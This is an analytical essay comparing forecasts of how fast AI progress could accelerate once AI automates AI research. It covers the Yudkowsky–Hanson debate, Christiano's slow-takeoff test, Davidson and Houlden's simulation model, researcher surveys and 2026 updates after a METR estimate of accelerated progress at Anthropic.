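Anyone who predicts takeoff speed has to decide how far chips, data, experiments and human choices would slow it down. Early forecasters did this almost entirely in words. Since 2023, several forecasters have used models with explicit estimates, and even the fast forecasts now include some of the obstacles that sceptics raise.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

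In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated takeoff speed on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to race ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He reasoned that people had improved their tools while their brains stayed much the same, but an AI that rewrote its own code would be improving its ability to make further improvements. He argued that this process would grow steadily only if diminishing returns had exactly the right strength, and would otherwise fizzle out or explode. The growth models described earlier have a threshold of this kind, although growth just above and just below it can look similar for a long time.

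Hanson replied that capability comes mostly from a huge stock of knowledge and tools, which many people build up and trade, so one project was unlikely to outgrow everyone else. He still thought growth could be fast, and suggested in a separate article that year that the world economy might come to double every week to month once machines could do human work. The two disagreed more about where the growth would happen than about whether it would be fast. Neither said much about training runs or experimental compute, which mattered far less to the small AI programs of the time. Yudkowsky gave a wider range in 2013, estimating that an explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds" (quoted in Davidson and Houlden, 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*).

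In 2018, Paul Christiano argued for a slower takeoff. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build a slightly worse one, which competing companies will already be using to make money. He therefore expected growth in world output to speed up over several years, so his test is whether output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

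This argument doesn't depend on any particular bottleneck, but it requires early systems to spread through the economy quickly. Yudkowsky objected that self-driving cars might become practical only a few years before superintelligence, and that getting permission to put them on the roads could take longer. If so, obstacles outside AI companies would make takeoff look more sudden by Christiano's test, because they would hold back economic growth while AI research accelerated.

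### From arguments to models

In 2023, Tom Davidson modelled takeoff as gradual automation. In his model, software and chips improve faster and investors spend more on computing power as AI takes over more research tasks. Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and his median estimate was about three years. The model includes diminishing returns, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and limits on how quickly spending on chips can grow, but it leaves out data.

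*AI 2027* instead estimates how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without AI, then divides by the expected speed-up from AI, allowing for limited experimental compute. According to Davidson and Houlden, the median forecast was eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, and the scenario reaches superintelligence in every field five months later. They estimate, very roughly, that this would fit ten years of AI progress into 13 months.

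Their own forecast starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The stock of chips stays constant from then on. What happens next depends on three numbers:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster than it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort (r) are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
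- Software can become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits, which is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

Davidson and Houlden drew random values from these ranges and simulated the result. They put the chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%. They estimate that *AI 2027*'s median scenario is faster than about 80% of their simulations.

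After the initial jump, the feedback loop changes the pace as follows:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The parameter p measures how much extra labour helps, so doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the speed of research by 2^p. Suppose p is 0.5. With the median r of 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 94% as long as the one before, so even a thousandfold gain in efficiency would less than double the pace of progress. If r is 3.6, each doubling takes 78% as long as the one before. If r is 0.4, each takes 68% longer, and progress soon slows.

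The initial jump matters more than the feedback in a typical simulation. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of recent AI progress and chips the other half, so three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress. The median simulation's eightfold jump in pace would be enough even if the pace never increased again. Their range for the jump gives about a 60% chance of a value above 6, which matches their final result. The match may partly be a coincidence, since the feedback speeds up some simulations and slows down others, but it suggests that the size of the jump is the first assumption to question for anyone who doubts the forecast.

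The table compares the main forecasts.

| Forecast | Mechanism | Predicted speed | Obstacles included | Left out or given little weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One AI project rewrites its own code | Weeks or hours | Diminishing returns | Training time, experimental compute |
| Hanson, 2008 | Growth across the whole economy as machines take over human work | World output doubles every week to month | The need for widely shared knowledge and tools | A strong loop inside one company |
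| Christiano, 2018 | Companies put each weaker system to use before a stronger one exists | A four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling | Gradual improvement | Slow adoption, estimates for specific bottlenecks |
| Davidson, 2023 | Automation improves software and chips and attracts investment | About three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Diminishing returns, unautomated tasks, chip spending | Data |
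| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI shortens the work that human researchers would have to do | About 13 months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Human research time, experimental compute | Detailed estimates of returns to research |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips | 60% chance of three years' progress in one, 20% chance of ten | Diminishing returns, duplicated work, fixed compute, a ceiling, retraining (in one version) | Pauses by people, radically new methods, growth in chips |

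### What a sceptic has to show

Many forecasters who expect a fast takeoff have considered the usual objections. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, discusses limited compute for experiments, the remaining need for humans, and ideas getting harder to find. It concludes that none of these is enough to definitively slow progress. To rebut such a forecast, a sceptic therefore has to show that it omits or underestimates an obstacle, rather than just point out that experiments need chips.

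Forecasts may well understate compute as an obstacle. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so enough AI researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips. If the elasticity were 0.71, a fixed stock of chips would limit research to about six times today's speed, and software alone could bring at most about three years of progress in one year. The main reason to doubt that limit is Davidson's argument that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need.

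Davidson and Houlden leave human decisions out of their forecast. They assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system, check that it is safe or assess legal risks. If software progress were eight times faster and the company stopped for three months of the year, it would still achieve six years of software progress that year, which is exactly enough for three years of overall progress. Ordinary pauses would therefore change the forecast only moderately, but governments or companies could choose longer ones.

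Davidson and Houlden partly account for data. They count it as software, so the historical trends they extrapolate reflect past work on improving datasets. But those trends do not reflect the "paradigm tax", the extra work of teaching AI about techniques it has just invented.

Some omissions make the forecast too slow. AI companies would probably keep adding chips during an intelligence explosion, and AI might discover a very different and much better way to learn. The low end of the range for the initial jump, twofold, also looks outdated. Cotra's calculation implies that algorithms at Anthropic are already improving two to three times as fast as before, while people still do part of the research. If so, it would be surprising if full automation brought only a twofold jump.

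Davidson and Houlden describe their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the exact numbers. They are least certain about the upper limit on efficiency gains. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, but their figures for improvements beyond that involve a fair amount of guesswork.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

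*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had formerly worked at one and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Researchers named compute more often than any other constraint, in 11 interviews. Five named data, including a scientist at a frontier company who said it "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

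These counts are a poor guide to how serious each obstacle is. Some researchers who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Sixteen interviews included some technical doubt about an explosion, but only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics disagreed more, and several thought automation would take major breakthroughs. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while one PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field.

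The interviews offer several explanations for this split. Company researchers have watched models overcome one supposed limit after another, and they can see unreleased systems. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Academic culture rewards criticism, and one participant said that talking about an intelligence explosion could make an academic look like a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. These explanations don't establish which group is right, although company researchers did have more relevant evidence.

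Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts or recommendations. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the comparisons between groups. The interviews took place before most of the advances of 2026. One participant suggested watching for when AI made researchers ten times as productive, and Cotra now guesses that AI has had about that effect at Anthropic.

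### A small forecasting study

Around the same time, METR (2025) published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excelled in general forecasting competitions, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, so that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms.

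The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely and considered post-training the area most likely to speed up rapidly. The deadline also makes the condition stricter than it sounds, because if progress continued at the old pace until mid-2027, it would then have to be about 3.7 times faster for the next year and a half.

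METR then asked how particular results would change the forecasts. When forecasters assumed that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Assuming that AI had beaten people on day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, because many already expected this to happen by 2027. One forecaster explained that the shorter tasks did not capture originality and open-ended planning. Experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a specialist panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

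The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and expected people to intervene, so for them the obstacles mattered most after the research had sped up.

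METR calls the results only suggestive. There were so few participants that a median could move if one or two people changed their minds, and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently from others.

### The disagreement of November 2026

On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which changed several forecasts within days. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

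Much depends on whether the pace of progress keeps increasing. Suppose it starts at twice the old rate and doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate. The first two years' worth would take 12 months, the next six months, and the one after that three, for a total of six years' worth in 21 months. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate instead, the same 21 months would bring three and a half years' worth. METR's published estimate describes the present pace, so it can't be used to tell which of these will happen.

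Cotra had already found her own forecasts too cautious. In January 2026, she guessed that by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A month later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could already succeed half the time at tasks that take about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, to the point that a company could fire its whole technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed.

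The same essay suggests why long projects might be easier for AI than they look. Several people can't usefully split the job of fixing one small bug, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks. Once AI could reliably do two weeks of work, some agents could manage the project while others did the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole, and just dividing up a six-month project might take two months. This objection is a version of the argument about hidden complexity, with a rough estimate of the time involved.

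In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster, which put the company five months ahead of their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. They now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, an AI system will arrive in 2027 that companies would prefer to the best human research team. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

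They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also kept only the simulations from their existing model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration, which moved the median to February 2027.

That last result deserves caution because, less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. The group is therefore relying on a small and unusual set of simulations, and it could not establish why the model had been wrong. Several of its other methods also depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures, so the agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

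Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, drew a more moderate conclusion by splitting the feedback loop into three links. He now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed, and that research effort produces somewhat more progress. But he has only slightly raised his estimate of how much extra labour helps when chips are scarce. METR's finding is evidence against the view that more labour barely helps, but it does not test whether compute would limit research to several times today's pace. Davidson says an intelligence explosion is now more likely but that things "could still go either way".

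Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both *AI 2027* and the November update, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil traces the disagreement to the assumption that AI could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He accepts that AI might improve itself this way, but doubts that the evidence is strong enough to expect many tenfold gains before progress stalls. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and a co-author were already sceptical in 2025 that there would be more than one such gain, whereas even the lowest ceiling in their own simulations allows six.

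Kokotajlo thinks there is a slightly better than even chance that AI will take over all AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will then "melt away relatively quickly" as automated researchers solve them. Erdil instead treats data as an input that stays roughly fixed while software improves. A large improvement in how quickly AI learns unfamiliar work, without new chips or new human data, would be strong evidence for Kokotajlo's view.

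Erdil is sceptical of this loop but not of AI progress in general. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Christiano's views have also changed a lot. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. World output is nowhere near doubling over four years, so if superintelligence arrived that soon and output then doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast by the test he proposed in 2018.

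### Whether mathematics is a fair guide

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind for a different reason. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His evidence includes METR's report and Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February, but he gives particular weight to mathematics.

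In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024, they could barely solve problems from school competitions, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel argues that AI did this by persisting and connecting ideas from different fields, and that AI research rewards the same abilities.

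A clear strength of the analogy is that AI succeeded at mathematics that many people thought required a kind of insight it lacked. Patel quotes Ord's objection that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without needing to do either. If AI research also consists largely of answering well-defined questions, a lack of taste may matter less than sceptics think.

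Solving more problems does not guarantee progress, even in mathematics. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is robustly superhuman at mathematics and the field still stalls, though he stresses that this is not a prediction. Such a stall is less of a worry for AI research if Patel is right that companies need working methods more than understanding.

The analogy with mathematics is weaker when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof without training anything, but a company has to train a model to check a training method. Suppose AI agents propose 100,000 methods. If each test takes ten chips for a day, a company with a million chips can try them all in one day. If each takes 1,000 chips for a day, the tests take 100 days. How far AI research will follow mathematics therefore depends heavily on how little computing a useful experiment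 needs.

A successful test may also be less conclusive than a proof. Patel argues in his replies to critics that the error in predicting unseen text is an extremely verifiable measure of progress in pretraining. The error itself can be verified, but lowering it in a small model does not guarantee a better large model or a more useful one.

Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because its main ingredient, a technique called attention, was already known. An AI that tirelessly connected existing ideas might well have found it sooner. But the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so the AI would have had to pick it out from thousands of other proposals using small tests that understated its value, or use scarce chips to run larger tests.
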